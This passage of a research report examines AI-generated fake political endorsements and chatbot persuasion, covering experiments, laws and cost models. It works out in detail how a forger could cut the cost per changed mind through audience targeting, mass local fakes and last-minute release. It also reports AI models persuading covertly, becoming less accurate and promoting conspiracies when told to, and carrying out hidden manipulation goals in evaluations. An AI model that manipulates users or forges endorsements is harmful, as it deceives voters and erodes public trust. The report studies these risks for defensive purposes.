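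In Sudan, a member of the public made a fake recording in which the paramilitary leader known as Hemedti appeared to conspire with civilian politicians, and said it was AI-generated. Others later shared it as authentic, and national television broadcast it.

The liar's dividend could affect endorsements in two ways. Opponents could dismiss a genuine endorsement as fake, and people who dislike the candidate would have a motive to believe them. The endorser can usually settle this dispute by repeating the endorsement. An endorser who regrets supporting a candidate could also claim that the video was fake, which is harder to disprove.

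### The law on unauthorised likenesses

No US federal law specifically regulates AI-generated political advertisements. Solender reports that four states prohibit certain political deepfakes and that 27 more require some form of disclosure. Texas bars campaigns from airing AI advertisements intended to influence an election in the 30 days before it. A Democratic candidate there argues that the period should begin 30 days before early voting, because many people vote before election day.

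Outside politics, Americans rely mainly on the FTC's rules against deceptive advertising and on state laws that protect a person's name and likeness. Tennessee has explicitly protected voices against AI imitation since July 2024. The NO FAKES Act would ban unauthorised digital replicas nationwide, but Sharma and colleagues list it only as a bill.

Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required people who publish deepfakes to disclose them, with the lighter rules for satire described earlier. This duty does not require them to get permission from the person shown. Whether they need permission depends on privacy, data protection and national law. China's Civil Code prohibits people from using technology to forge someone's likeness in violation of that person's rights, and gives voices similar protection.

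English law gives people no general right to control the use of their image, but celebrities can sue over a false endorsement. In 2002 the racing driver Eddie Irvine won a case against the radio station Talksport, which had altered a photograph of him holding a mobile phone so that he appeared to be holding a radio. The Court of Appeal later set the damages at £25,000, based on what Irvine would have charged for a real endorsement. Courts can apply the same principle to an AI-made picture, but only if the celebrity can find out who made it.

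## AI persuasion without a famous name, and what the stated source adds

A campaign can also have an AI chatbot argue its case without impersonating anyone. Faking an endorsement is therefore worth the risk mainly if it moves people further than a good argument would. In the bridge-bond example, the unsigned argument gained 4 points and the governor's name added another 3. For AI, researchers have measured the effect of unsigned arguments far more thoroughly than the additional effect of a trusted name.

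### How far argument alone moves people

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest set of experiments, with 76,977 responses from British adults who discussed one of 707 political issues with one of 19 AI models. Participants rated their agreement with a policy from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation that lasted nine minutes on average. In the average condition, their agreement moved 9.4 points further towards the AI's side than that of people who had no persuasive conversation.

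Most people would see a fake endorsement once, as a post or a picture, so a nine-minute chat is a poor comparison. Some participants instead read a 200-word message written by the AI. Chatting moved people more than reading the message did, by 2.9 points (41%) for GPT-4o and 3.6 points (52%) for GPT-4.5, so the messages alone must have moved people by about 7 points. If the ratings had a standard deviation of 25 to 30, that is a *d* of 0.23 to 0.28, close to the 0.24 that Knoll and Matthes found for adding a celebrity to an advertisement. The comparison is rough, since one figure concerns policies and the other mostly consumer products, but it suggests that a short AI-written message with no famous name attached can have about as much effect as a celebrity endorsement.

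The models seem to persuade mainly by supplying facts. The researchers randomly assigned them one of eight persuasion strategies, and the most effective was to give facts and evidence. It moved people by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for a basic instruction to be as persuasive as possible. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the basic instruction, and tailoring the argument to the individual added only 0.4 points. Across strategies, each extra checkable claim was associated with another 0.3 points of persuasion.

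An endorsement is also a checkable claim, so a chatbot that invents a doctor's approval adds one more claim to its argument. If that claim had an average effect, it would add 0.3 points, a tenth of the governor's effect. But the 0.3 comes from comparing whole strategies, which differ in more than their number of claims. It also doesn't show whether a claim about who supports a policy persuades people more than one about what the policy costs.

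It is less clear whether the claims need to be true. Overall, 81% were accurate, but the most persuasive models became less accurate when told to use more information. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, accuracy fell from 78% to 62%. But when Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it was no more persuasive. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 3,996 Americans in which chatbots could strengthen belief in a conspiracy theory as well as weaken it. Telling the chatbots to say only accurate things, however, made them much worse at strengthening it.

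The two results are consistent if falsehoods help persuade people mainly when true arguments are scarce. Most policy disputes have real facts on both sides, but few facts support a conspiracy theory. By the same reasoning, an invented endorsement should be most useful to someone whose cause has neither good arguments nor respectable supporters.

### Voters and candidates

Lin and colleagues tested whether AI could change people's views of candidates before the 2024 US election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes the US experiment, in which more than 2,300 people exchanged three rounds of messages with a model that argued for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Views shifted by 2.3 to 3.9 points in the United States, according to Science in Poland's *AI chatbots can sway voters more than traditional political ads*,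 and by an average of about ten points in Canada and Poland, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs?* Americans probably held firmer opinions of Trump and Harris than Canadians and Poles did of their own candidates. Celebrity endorsements also did little for Trump or Harris, but those firm opinions could be the reason, so the weak effect does not show that endorsers are less persuasive than arguments.

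Facts mattered here too. Science in Poland reports that the effect fell by more than half when the model could not use them. Participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them (Nature Asia, 2025), so the effect did not depend on the chatbots seeming neutral. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, by Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), similarly found that newer models outperform standard campaign advertisements.

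Arguments and endorsements differ most in their effect on opponents. Scimex's *Can AI chatbots be used to influence voters?* reports that the chatbots appeared to persuade people who opposed their candidate more than people who already leaned toward that candidate. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and method would move people by 15.9 points on average, and by 26.5 points if they initially disagreed. Opponents have more room to move, which explains part of the difference. But the same was true in the endorsement experiments, where Trump's support for the invented candidate Terry Mitchell made Democrats like Mitchell less. Someone trying to persuade the other side would probably do better with an unsigned argument than with an endorsement from a person their own side admires.

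### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants discussed a British policy by text with either an AI or a human, without knowing which. The table shows how far each kind of human moved participants on a 100-point scale.

| Human persuader | Effect in points | 95% interval |
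| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 3.3 to 6.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.4 to 8.5 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.8 to 8.7 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 | 6.8 to 9.7 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 7.7 to 11.8 |

AI moved them by about 13 points. The debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. During the coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have written in their place.

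The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. They attribute the lost advantage to a drop in checkable claims, from about 37 per conversation to 12. The number of claims can't be the whole explanation, because the coached debaters matched the slowed-down AI with only about five per conversation.

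The AI also raised more money than professional canvassers in a separate experiment, where participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average donation by 21 pence, and the canvassers increased it by 7 pence. The experiment measured real behaviour, though the stakes were tiny.

These persuaders were all strangers to the people they talked to. Hackenburg and colleagues caution that AI's advantage may not extend to persuaders whom the audience already knows and trusts, and synthetic endorsements exploit that kind of trust. Their experiments are therefore good evidence of what a forger could achieve without a famous name, but they don't measure how much the name would add.

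Most of the persuasion wears off. In the 2025 experiments, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Lin and colleagues found that about a third of the shift in voters' opinions remained after some weeks, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions*. When Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted participants after 5 to 10 months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95% interval 0.4 to 3.3), which is still a lot that long after one conversation. The human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable, and the effect on donations had also disappeared.

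### Persuasion in everyday use

Participants in these experiments agreed to a political discussion, which few people would do with a campaign's chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a chatbot for eight weeks. One group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single conversation in which the AI openly tried to persuade them.

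| Treatment | Effect in standard deviations | Effect on a yes-or-no policy question |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Eight weeks of covert argument | 0.034 | 1 point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 points |

The gap mostly reflects differences in exposure. The open conversation presented the whole case to everyone, while the covert chatbot had to wait for its subject to come up. Most people rarely discuss economic policy with a chatbot, so many participants may have read few or none of its arguments. The gap therefore does not show that arguments work better when people know somebody is trying to persuade them, but it is the best evidence so far of how small the field discount can be for persuasion that requires a conversation.

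Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that the effects found in studies have not appeared in the real world at all. This is a fair challenge to predictions of mass persuasion, but a shift of one or two points would be very hard to notice in an election result.

This problem affects fake endorsements less, because people can take them in at a glance. A trusted figure's name could therefore persuade less than an argument does in an experiment and still change more minds outside the experiment.

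### Machine authorship and political allegiance

Telling people that AI wrote a message seems to make little difference to how much it persuades them. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, policy messages made participants 9.7 points more favourable on average, and adding an AI label changed this by about 0.1 points. The effect was slightly smaller with the AI label than with a label crediting a human policy expert, a difference of −1.0 points (interval −2.9 to 0.8).

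Those two results imply that crediting a human expert added about 1.2 points to the effect of the unlabelled message, with an interval of roughly −0.7 to 3.0. This is the effect of an anonymous endorser, and it is small beside the effect of the message. The 9.7-point estimate may be too high, because no group answered the questions twice without reading a message in between. The researchers also told the model to cite experts in the text, so even the unlabelled version relied partly on expert authority. They chose subjects on which few people have firm views, such as pay for college athletes, so readers were likely to put up little resistance to a good argument.

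A different cue, a warning of political bias, had a much larger effect. DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026), in *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, recruited 2,144 Americans who believed something that most economists reject, for example that tax cuts pay for themselves. Some first read that ChatGPT's training data leaned towards the party they opposed. A stronger version added a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, with Trump or the Democrat Nancy Pelosi, whichever the participant would dislike. ChatGPT then tried to change participants' minds in a three-round conversation.

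| What participants saw first | Fall in agreement with the false belief (0–4 scale) | Reduction in the effect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No warning | 1.20 | – |
| Warning of bias towards the other party | 0.93 | 23% (9% to 35%) |
| The same, with the photograph | 0.86 | 28% (16% to 40%) |

Any effect added by the photograph, which resembles an endorsement by an unpopular politician, was too small to distinguish from chance. Participants who received the stronger warning wrote more and argued back more, but they still gave up much of their false belief.

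The stronger warning may have reduced persuasion by more than 28%. Everyone in the experiment held a false belief at the start, and some people who give an extreme answer once will give a milder one the next time, whatever they have read in between. No comparison group discussed another subject, so the measured shift of 1.20 includes any such drift. If drift accounted for 0.2 of it, the stronger warning would have removed about a third of the real persuasion.

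The two experiments do not contradict each other, because the cues give people different information. An AI label tells people how a text was produced, whereas a warning that the AI favours the other party suggests what the text may be meant to achieve, which bears on the trustworthiness half of source credibility. DiGiuseppe and Robison had another group read that AI systems can be biased, with no mention of a party. Both partisan warnings reduced persuasion significantly more than this general one, so it was the direction of the bias that put people off.

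The difference isn't just a matter of sample size either. A 28% cut in a 9.7-point effect would be 2.7 points, and the interval for the AI label against no label allows a loss of at most 1.7 points. This gap is weaker evidence than it appears, though, because 31% of people who saw no label already guessed that AI had written the message.

Stanford Graduate School of Business' *AI Writes Persuasive Political Messages. Could They Change Your Mind?* describes experiments in which participants were more open to the opposing side's view when they thought that AI, rather than a person, was presenting it. They may have assumed that AI doesn't take sides. In that case, AI would lose this advantage if people came to see it as partisan.

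Experiments on persuasive intent mostly fit the same pattern. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) covered 60 British policy issues and found that an AI label had little effect, while disclosing that the chatbot intended to persuade reduced its influence by an estimated 2 points or more on every issue. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) seem to disagree in *Just the Facts*, where an AI was about as good at talking people out of a conspiracy theory when they had been told it would try. But only 132 people received this disclosure, and the experiment was designed to detect a halving of the effect, so it could easily have missed a 28% reduction. Their clearest result was that the AI became much less persuasive when they told it to persuade without facts or evidence.

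A forged endorsement gives people false information about a source's allegiance, which is the kind of cue that affects persuasion. But these experiments measured the effect of making people suspicious of a source, so they don't show that making people trust one would increase persuasion by as much. Most participants began with no strong view of ChatGPT's politics, and it already persuaded them well.

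### Whether the endorser adds to the argument or replaces it

The endorser's effect might not depend on the argument, so that the governor's name adds 3 points whether the argument is good, bad or missing. Alternatively, the name might replace the argument for people who pay little attention. They see who supports the bond and stop reading, while people who read closely judge the argument and ignore the name.

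These are hard to tell apart. Suppose half the readers in the bridge-bond example read closely and half skim. The table shows hypothetical gains in support, in percentage points.

| What people see | Effects add up: everyone | Name substitutes: close readers | Name substitutes: skimmers | Name substitutes: average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Argument only | 4 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Name only | 3 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
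| Both | 7 | 8 | 6 | 7 |

An experiment that shows people the argument, the name, both or neither would produce the same four averages under either account, unless the researchers also vary how much attention people pay.

The two accounts lead to different predictions outside the experiment. Suppose only one person in four reads closely on a phone. If the name substitutes for the argument, the argument's average effect falls from 4 points to 2, and the name's rises from 3 to 4.5. If their effects add, there is no reason to expect the name's effect to rise when people read less closely.

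A 1981 experiment by Richard Petty, John Cacioppo and Rachel Goldman varied all three things. They gave students strong or weak arguments for a new final exam and attributed them to an expert or an inexpert source. Students who thought the exam would affect them responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to the source. This is good evidence for substitution, at least among students and when the source's expertise is relevant.

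Tappin, Berinsky and Rand found that a party leader's opposition does not weaken an argument, which gives more support to the view that the effects of the source and the argument add together. But survey participants usually read what researchers show them, so this result applies mainly to attentive people.

The closest test with AI concerns an adviser's track record instead of a famous name. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people answer reasoning questions with help from an AI that had earlier given them either good or bad advice. In one experiment, the AI either discussed the question with them or just stated an answer, which is roughly an endorsement without an argument. Discussion was much more persuasive than the bare answer. A good track record also helped, but only if participants had learned whether the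 earlier advice was right. Its benefit was not significantly larger for discussions than for bare answers. This is the expected result if the effects of discussion and track record add together, although the experiment could have missed a modest interaction.

The bias experiment does not settle the matter either. Calling its result a 28% cut implies that distrust weakens the argument in proportion to its strength, but a fixed loss of 0.34 points on the scale would fit the data equally well, since no group saw the warning without the correction. Participants also argued back, which suggests that the source changed how they handled the argument. Neither simple account allows for that.

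None of these AI experiments compared an AI-written argument under a trusted person's name with the name alone and the argument alone. Until an experiment does this with both careful and distracted readers, applying the same field discount to names and arguments is risky.

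## What a changed mind would cost and how far fakes could scale

Turning an experimental result into a price requires choosing a field discount, and the price depends on that choice more than on almost anything else. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Zhongren Chen, Joshua Kalla and four colleagues used such a calculation to compare the cost of persuading a voter through a video advertisement with the cost of doing so through a chatbot. They did not study fake endorsements, but their method needs only small changes to cover them.

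### $100 for video, $48 to $74 for chatbots

The two trials had 10,417 participants in total. In the first, in December 2024, some people watched a three-minute video of a teacher who supported letting undocumented immigrants pay the lower tuition that state colleges charge residents. Others discussed the policy with a chatbot, and a comparison group watched something unrelated. The video and the chatbot each raised support by about 13 points immediately, and support was still about 5 points higher five weeks later. The second trial compared a newer chatbot with real campaign advertisements of 30 to 60 seconds on three policies, and their effects on support differed by only 0.1 points (95% interval about −2 to 2).

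Chen and colleagues then calculated the cost of video in four steps:

1. Campaign practitioners told them that 1,000 views on YouTube cost about $50 in the 2024 election, or 5 cents per view.
2. A view has a lasting effect of 5 points when people have to watch.
3. Only 1% of that effect survives outside the study, which leaves 0.05 points, or one persuaded viewer in 2,000.
4. Two thousand views at 5 cents each cost $100.

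The 1% comes from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, who estimated how much of an immediate 16-point effect would remain one day after people saw the video as an unskippable YouTube advertisement. The median estimate was 14%, with a range of 1% to 60%. Chen and colleagues used the lowest estimate because field experiments often find minimal effects and experts tend to overestimate persuasion. With the median, the cost would have been about $7.

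The 5-point figure is less of a problem, though it is only a rough average of three questions about tuition and financial aid. On the tuition question alone, the video's effect after five weeks was 7 points (95% interval 3 to 11). That would put the cost at about $71, or $47 to $152 with sampling noise included. That range is small compared with the disagreement among the experts.

For chatbots, the main expense was finding people to talk to them. An advertising campaign on Meta's platforms cost $199.74 and produced 55 conversations, or $3.68 each after adding 5 cents for computing. Offering people $1 to take part lowered the cost to $2.64 per conversation, and recruiting through the survey platform Prolific cost $2.39. Dividing these costs by 5 points (0.05) gives the published range of $48 to $74 per persuaded voter.

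That division includes no field discount. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they counted the chatbots at 100% of their survey effect but video at 1%. The table applies the same discount to both.

| Method | Cost per view or conversation | No discount | 14% survives | 1% survives |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Video advertisement | $0.05 | $1 | $7 | $100 |
| Chatbot, through Prolific | $2.39 | $48 | $341 | $4,780 |
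| Chatbot, Meta advertisement with $1 payment | $2.64 | $53 | $377 | $5,280 |
| Chatbot, Meta advertisement without payment | $3.68 | $74 | $526 | $7,360 |

The published comparison uses the video figure from the last column but the chatbot figures from the "no discount" column. When both come from the same column, video is 48 to 74 times cheaper than chatbots, whatever the discount.

Treating chatbots and video equally probably understates chatbots' effect, since somebody who types replies is paying more attention than somebody waiting for a YouTube video to start. If 1% is right for video, chatbots could match it if 48% to 74% of their effect lasts. If 14% is right, a conversation would need a lasting effect of 33 to 52 points, which is not possible. Users also wrote little in the Meta conversations, and in 59% of the paid ones they typed nothing. Chen and colleagues excluded those but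 counted anyone who wrote at least one message. Requiring two messages raises the cost from $53 to $73.

These prices are from early 2025, and both halves of the chatbot calculation have probably improved since. Hackenburg and colleagues found in 2026 that AI persuades better than expert humans do, and cite reports that campaigns already use AI to hold text conversations with voters. A campaign that reaches people who are already chatting pays little more than the 5 cents for computing.

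### The cost of a fake endorsement

The same calculation works for a fake endorsement once it includes the cost of making the fake:

cost per changed mind = (price per view + production cost ÷ views) ÷ (field discount × average effect when seen)

A changed mind here means a net gain of one supporter, so a fake that wins over three people and repels one has changed two minds. The average effect covers both viewers who believe the fake and those who don't, as in the earlier formula for deepfakes.

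The next table shows how much the first two inputs matter on their own. It keeps the average effect at 5 points and ignores production costs. The prices per 1,000 views are the practitioners' $50; the $8.55 that Larsen and colleagues paid in 2021 to show Trump's vaccine message on YouTube; and $2.70, the bottom of Google's range for ads that viewers can't skip.

| Price per 1,000 views | 1% survives | 14% survives | 60% survives |
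| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $50 | $100 | $7.14 | $1.67 |
| $8.55 | $17.10 | $1.22 | $0.29 |
| $2.70 | $5.40 | $0.39 | $0.09 |

For the same message, the cost per changed mind falls from $100 to 39 cents if we use the lowest price and the median expert's discount, and to 9 cents if we use the most optimistic expert's discount. Larsen and colleagues' estimate of about a dollar per extra vaccination is close to the middle of the table, but their interval includes no effect, so it doesn't rule out the table's highest costs.

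Total campaign spending gives a reason to doubt the lowest cost estimates. *Causal Inference with Video Features as Treatments* (2026) reports that federal and gubernatorial campaigns in the 2024 cycle spent more than $5 billion on television and radio and another $1.3 billion on Meta and Google. At $7.14 per changed mind, $6.3 billion would have changed about 880 million minds, more than twice the population of the United States. Opposing advertisements partly cancel each other out, and many reached the same people repeatedly. The tenth view does much less than the first, so any figure from this formula applies to the first minds a campaign changes, not the average one.

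The next step is to replace the 5 points with an estimate based on what is known about endorsers. That requires several guesses, which the table marks as assumed.

| Input | Value | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Price per view | $0.05 | Practitioners' estimate for the 2024 election |
| Field discount | 14% | Assumed; the experts were judging a genuine video with an argument |
| Share who believe the fake | 58.7% | Assumed; taken from the Utah experiment, where the speakers were unknown |
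| Effect on non-believers | 0 or −1 point | Assumed |
| Production cost | $3 | List price for 30 seconds of AI video |
| Views | 1 million, all paid for | Assumed |
| Removal, denial by the endorser, unpaid sharing | None | Assumed |

With these inputs, the cost depends on the endorser as follows.

| Effect on people who believe it | Cost if non-believers don't move | Cost if non-believers move 1 point away |
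| --- | --- | --- |
| +5.5 points (Fauci on a future vaccine) | $11 | $13 |
| +3 points (the hypothetical governor) | $20 | $26 |
| +1 point (agreement with Taylor Swift on library books) | $61 | $205 |
| 0 (Governor Perry's recorded calls) | No gain at any price | Loses one supporter per $86 |
| −9.2 points (Trump on a future vaccine, all adults) | Loses one supporter per $7 | Loses one supporter per $6 |

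The zero deserves more weight than its place in the table suggests, because it comes from a field trial with a real endorser whom the audience had reason to trust. The most favourable row comes from a survey about a vaccine that didn't exist yet. Baxter-King and colleagues' interval for Fauci runs from 0.8 to 10.2 points, and that uncertainty alone means a changed mind could cost anywhere from $6 to $76.

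All these figures would be 14 times higher with the 1% discount, so the governor's $20 would become $284. They are also based on effects measured immediately. If an endorsement's effect fades as fast as that of the teacher's video, a forger who needs people to stay persuaded for five weeks would pay about $53 instead of $20.

The second column shows why doubters matter most for weak endorsers. If doubters move 1 point away from the endorsed view, the fake still shifts average opinion toward it when more than a quarter of viewers believe the fake and move 3 points, but more than half must believe it if believers move only 1 point.

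Chiang and Knight's estimates need no field discount because they come from newspaper readers in ordinary life. They estimate that the most surprising endorsements moved about 3% of readers, which would be very cheap at 5 cents a reader. But those readers had chosen the newspaper and had often read it for years, and advertisers can't buy that relationship at that price.

### Production costs almost nothing

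Google's developer prices give a fair idea of what the computing costs. In December 2026, Google Cloud charges 3 to 24 cents for an image, depending on the model and resolution. A short written endorsement costs less than a cent. Video of a speaking avatar, which developers can use in live conversations, costs about 0.6 cents a second, or 19 cents for half a minute. Video generated from scratch at 720p costs about 10 cents a second, or $3 for half a minute. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash pricing* (Adi, 2026) gives the same rate for the newer version of the model in late November. A forger may have to use another company's model if Google's blocks imitations of real people, but that seems unlikely to change the order of magnitude of the cost.

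A million views at $50 per 1,000 cost $50,000, so the $3 video is 0.006% of the total. If the forger throws away 99 attempts, production costs $300, or 0.6% of the total. An editor's time would cost more than the computing. At Google's lowest advertising price, a million views cost $2,700, and 100 attempts would be a tenth of the total.

For real campaigns, too, generating a clip costs very little compared with the total cost of an advertisement. The 220 partly AI-made advertisements counted before the 2026 midterms cost about $620,000 each on average, based on figures in *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (Rogelberg, 2026). Generating a 30-second clip a thousand times would have added half a percent to that. Further price cuts by AI companies will therefore make almost no difference to the cost of persuading people through paid advertising.

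Production costs matter when the audience is tiny. A $3 video costs as much to make as 60 views at 5 cents each, or 1,100 views at the cheapest rate.

### What cheap fabrication does change

The largest saving from faking an endorsement is not having to pay for the endorser's consent. Suppose a real celebrity charges $1 million (an assumed fee) and moves people by 3 points. Over a million views, the fee adds $1 to each 5-cent view, and each changed mind costs $250, compared with $20 for the fake. Over 100 million views, the fee adds only a cent per view. The real endorsement then costs $14 per changed mind, less than the fake, because everybody believes it is genuine. With these numbers, the two cost the same per changed mind at about 28 million views. A rich national campaign therefore has little financial reason to forge an endorsement it could buy.

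Some endorsers would refuse any amount of money, though, and faking their endorsement still costs only $3. They include the surprising endorsers who persuade most when people believe them.

A forger can also use many local endorsers at once. For example, a forger could fake a video of a well-known doctor, coach or minister in each of 500 towns and buy 2,000 views per town. The videos would cost $1,500 and the views $50,000, so production would still be only 3% of the total. No campaign could persuade 500 such people to record a message in a week. The forger would need a photograph and a voice sample of each person, but many local figures have both online.

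It is unclear whether this would work. Researchers have rarely tested local endorsers, and in the Somali experiment clan elders and religious leaders lowered agreement with vaccination. *How social media creators shape mass politics* comes closest to testing many smaller voices, and its estimated effects on political position and participation were mostly within 0.1 of zero. People in a small town can also ask the doctor directly. And because the 500 videos would share a script and a purpose, once a journalist exposed one, the other 499 would be easy to find.

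Unpaid sharing could lower the cost more than anything else in the formula. If every 10 views lead to another 5 through sharing, and those lead to more at the same rate, the total is twice the number the forger paid for:

total views = paid views ÷ (1 − extra views generated by each view)

If each view leads to 0.5 more views, the governor's $20 falls to $10. At 0.9 it falls to $2, and at 1 or more the fake keeps spreading until no interested people are left to reach. These rates are assumptions, because none of the studies described here measured how far a fake endorsement spreads from each viewer. The typical rate is probably low, since most AI images got few views during the Canadian election, but a candidate's repost could raise it a lot.

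Views gained through sharing also change fewer minds than their number suggests, because people mostly share a flattering endorsement with others on their own side, who have the least room to change their views. Once views are free, the cost per changed mind is close to zero for any fake that persuades anyone, however few, so reach is the number to worry about.

### When backlash cancels the gain

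An endorser who attracts one group can repel another, so the average effect depends on who is watching. As an illustration, suppose a fake endorsement moves in-group viewers 3 points towards a policy and out-group viewers 9 points away. If *p* is the share of viewers who belong to the in-group, the fake gains supporters only when

3*p* > 9(1 − *p*), which means *p* > 75%.

In general, the in-group share has to exceed the out-group's loss divided by the sum of that loss and the in-group's gain. The table adds the cost, using the same assumptions as before and also assuming that non-believers don't change their beliefs.

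| In-group share of viewers | Average effect if believed | Cost per changed mind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | +3.0 points | $20 |
| 90% | +1.8 points | $34 |
| 80% | +0.6 points | $101 |
| 75% | 0 | No gain at any price |
| 50% | −3.0 points | Loses one supporter per $20 |

Just above the threshold, raising targeting accuracy from 80% to 90% triples the effect, so the forger should be willing to pay up to three times as much per view for the better audience.

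The numbers are invented but not extreme. Blatte and colleagues' estimates for the candidate Terry Mitchell, +5 among Republicans and −11 among Democrats, give a threshold of 69% Republicans in the audience. But the Republican estimate is noisy enough that the true effect could be a loss, and then no mix of the two parties would produce a net gain.

Targeting by place would often reach too small a share of Trump voters. Trump won 69% of the 2016 vote in the median county in Larsen and colleagues' trial. If viewers resembled voters, a fake Trump endorsement shown evenly across each county would reach an audience with fewer than 75% Trump voters in more than half of the counties. Choosing conservative channels would help, but they may not have enough advertising space. Google showed the vaccine advertisement on the Fox News channel more than on any other, yet that channel accounted for only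 about 2% of the 11.6 million showings.

The threshold also changes if one group is more likely to believe the fake. If 70% of the in-group and 50% of the out-group believe it, the threshold falls to 68%. If those shares are reversed, the threshold rises to 81%. The second case is quite possible, because people readily believe that a politician they dislike has endorsed something they dislike.

Keeping the audience narrow gets harder once the fake is public. Suppose a forger buys a million views with 95% in-group viewers, and then angry opponents repost the fake to another 500,000 people, of whom only 10% belong to the in-group. The in-group share drops to 67%, and the fake does the forger more harm than good. The opponents would probably say it was fake, though, which should soften the backlash.

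A forger can get around the problem by using a different endorser for each group, which is affordable when videos cost $3, or by pairing the divisive endorser with a neutral one. In Baxter-King and colleagues' first experiment, adding Fauci's name to Trump's removed the loss but did not produce a clear gain.

The condition matters most for vaccination or a referendum, where everyone's choice affects the outcome, and less in elections, where many out-group viewers would never have voted for the candidate.

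The same arithmetic favours attacks. A forger who links an opponent to somebody unpopular wants the 9-point loss, which outweighs the 3-point gain if more than 25% of viewers dislike the supposed supporter, so the forger can show the fake to a broad audience. That may help explain the midterm advertisements, described earlier, that showed opponents beside polarising Democrats.

### Attention, removal, denial and trust

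The formula implies that a forger with enough money could persuade everyone, but viewers' attention and advertising prices limit how many people fakes can persuade. Chen and colleagues cite YouTube's estimate that a month of advertising could reach 42 million viewers, which at one persuaded viewer in 2,000 yields 21,000 votes. To persuade more people, the forger has to find other outlets or show the same people more advertisements. Many viewers will also stop watching before the message appears. In the average county in Larsen and colleagues' trial, only 41% watched at least 10 of the advertisement's 27 seconds. Most of the audience would therefore miss a famous face that appeared at second 20, though almost everyone who looks at a still picture would see it. Prices also rise as an election approaches and campaigns bid for the same views.

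Removing a fake limits how many people see it but barely changes the cost of each changed mind. If the forger pays per view, a video that the platform deletes after 10,000 views has cost $500 in advertising and $3 to make, and the forger can upload another. Removal becomes expensive for the forger only if the forger also loses something hard to replace, such as an account. If the platform bans the account and a new one costs $200 (an assumed price), each of those 10,000 views costs an extra 2 cents, a rise of 40%. Removal does more against unpaid sharing, because deleting the first copy early also prevents the views that further sharing would have brought.

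A denial can undo a fake's effect on people who have already seen it. If 60% of those who believed the governor's endorsement hear the governor deny it and return to their original opinions, the fake keeps 40% of its effect and the cost rises from $20 to $51. If that 60% instead resent the deception and end up 2 points further from the bond than they began, their movement cancels out the 3-point gain among the other 40%. The 60% is a guess, since nobody seems to have measured what share of an audience hears such a denial. It must be higher for Taylor Swift than for a county sheriff.

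Releasing a fake on the evening before a vote leaves little time for a denial. It also lowers the cost of each changed mind, because the effect has had less time to fade. Using Chen and colleagues' immediate effect of 13 points instead of the lasting 5, their cost per changed mind falls from $100 to $38. Higher advertising prices that week would offset some of the saving, and one evening limits how many people a fake can reach.

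Falling trust is the hardest limit to quantify. As people see more fakes, fewer should believe the next one. If the share who believe the governor's endorsement drops from 58.7% to 30%, the cost per changed mind doubles to $40, or rises to $179 if doubters move 1 point in the opposite direction. In that second case, the fake loses more supporters than it gains once belief falls below 25%. Forgers could therefore ruin the method for each other, because each gains from making another fake while all share the loss of credibility.

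There is little evidence on how quickly this would happen. Travis Ridout, a co-director of the Wesleyan Media Project, told Rogelberg that voters may be tempted to stop believing anything, and that an AI advertisement can influence people even when they recognise it as AI. These are his expectations, not measurements. If trust falls so far that viewers believe only 60% of the real endorsements they see, those endorsements lose roughly 40% of their effect.

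## Evaluation designs for measuring the risk in AI models

Several inputs to the cost calculations are guesses, such as how many people would believe a fake endorsement and how much of the effect found in a study would occur outside it. AI developers could measure most of these inputs before releasing a model. No developer seems to have done this for synthetic endorsements, but Google DeepMind has published a thorough evaluation of a related danger, chatbots that manipulate their users.

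### Google DeepMind's manipulation experiments

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in nine experiments, one for each combination of subject (public policy, finance or health) and country (Britain, the United States or India). It measured how often the model uses a manipulative technique (propensity) separately from how much people's beliefs or behaviour change (efficacy).

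Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, for example on whether the police should use live facial recognition. The researchers then randomly split them into three groups. Two groups chatted with the model, which had a hidden goal of persuading them to take one side. In the "explicit steering" group, the researchers instructed the model to use particular manipulative techniques. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone or invent misinformation. The third group read cards that favoured one side.

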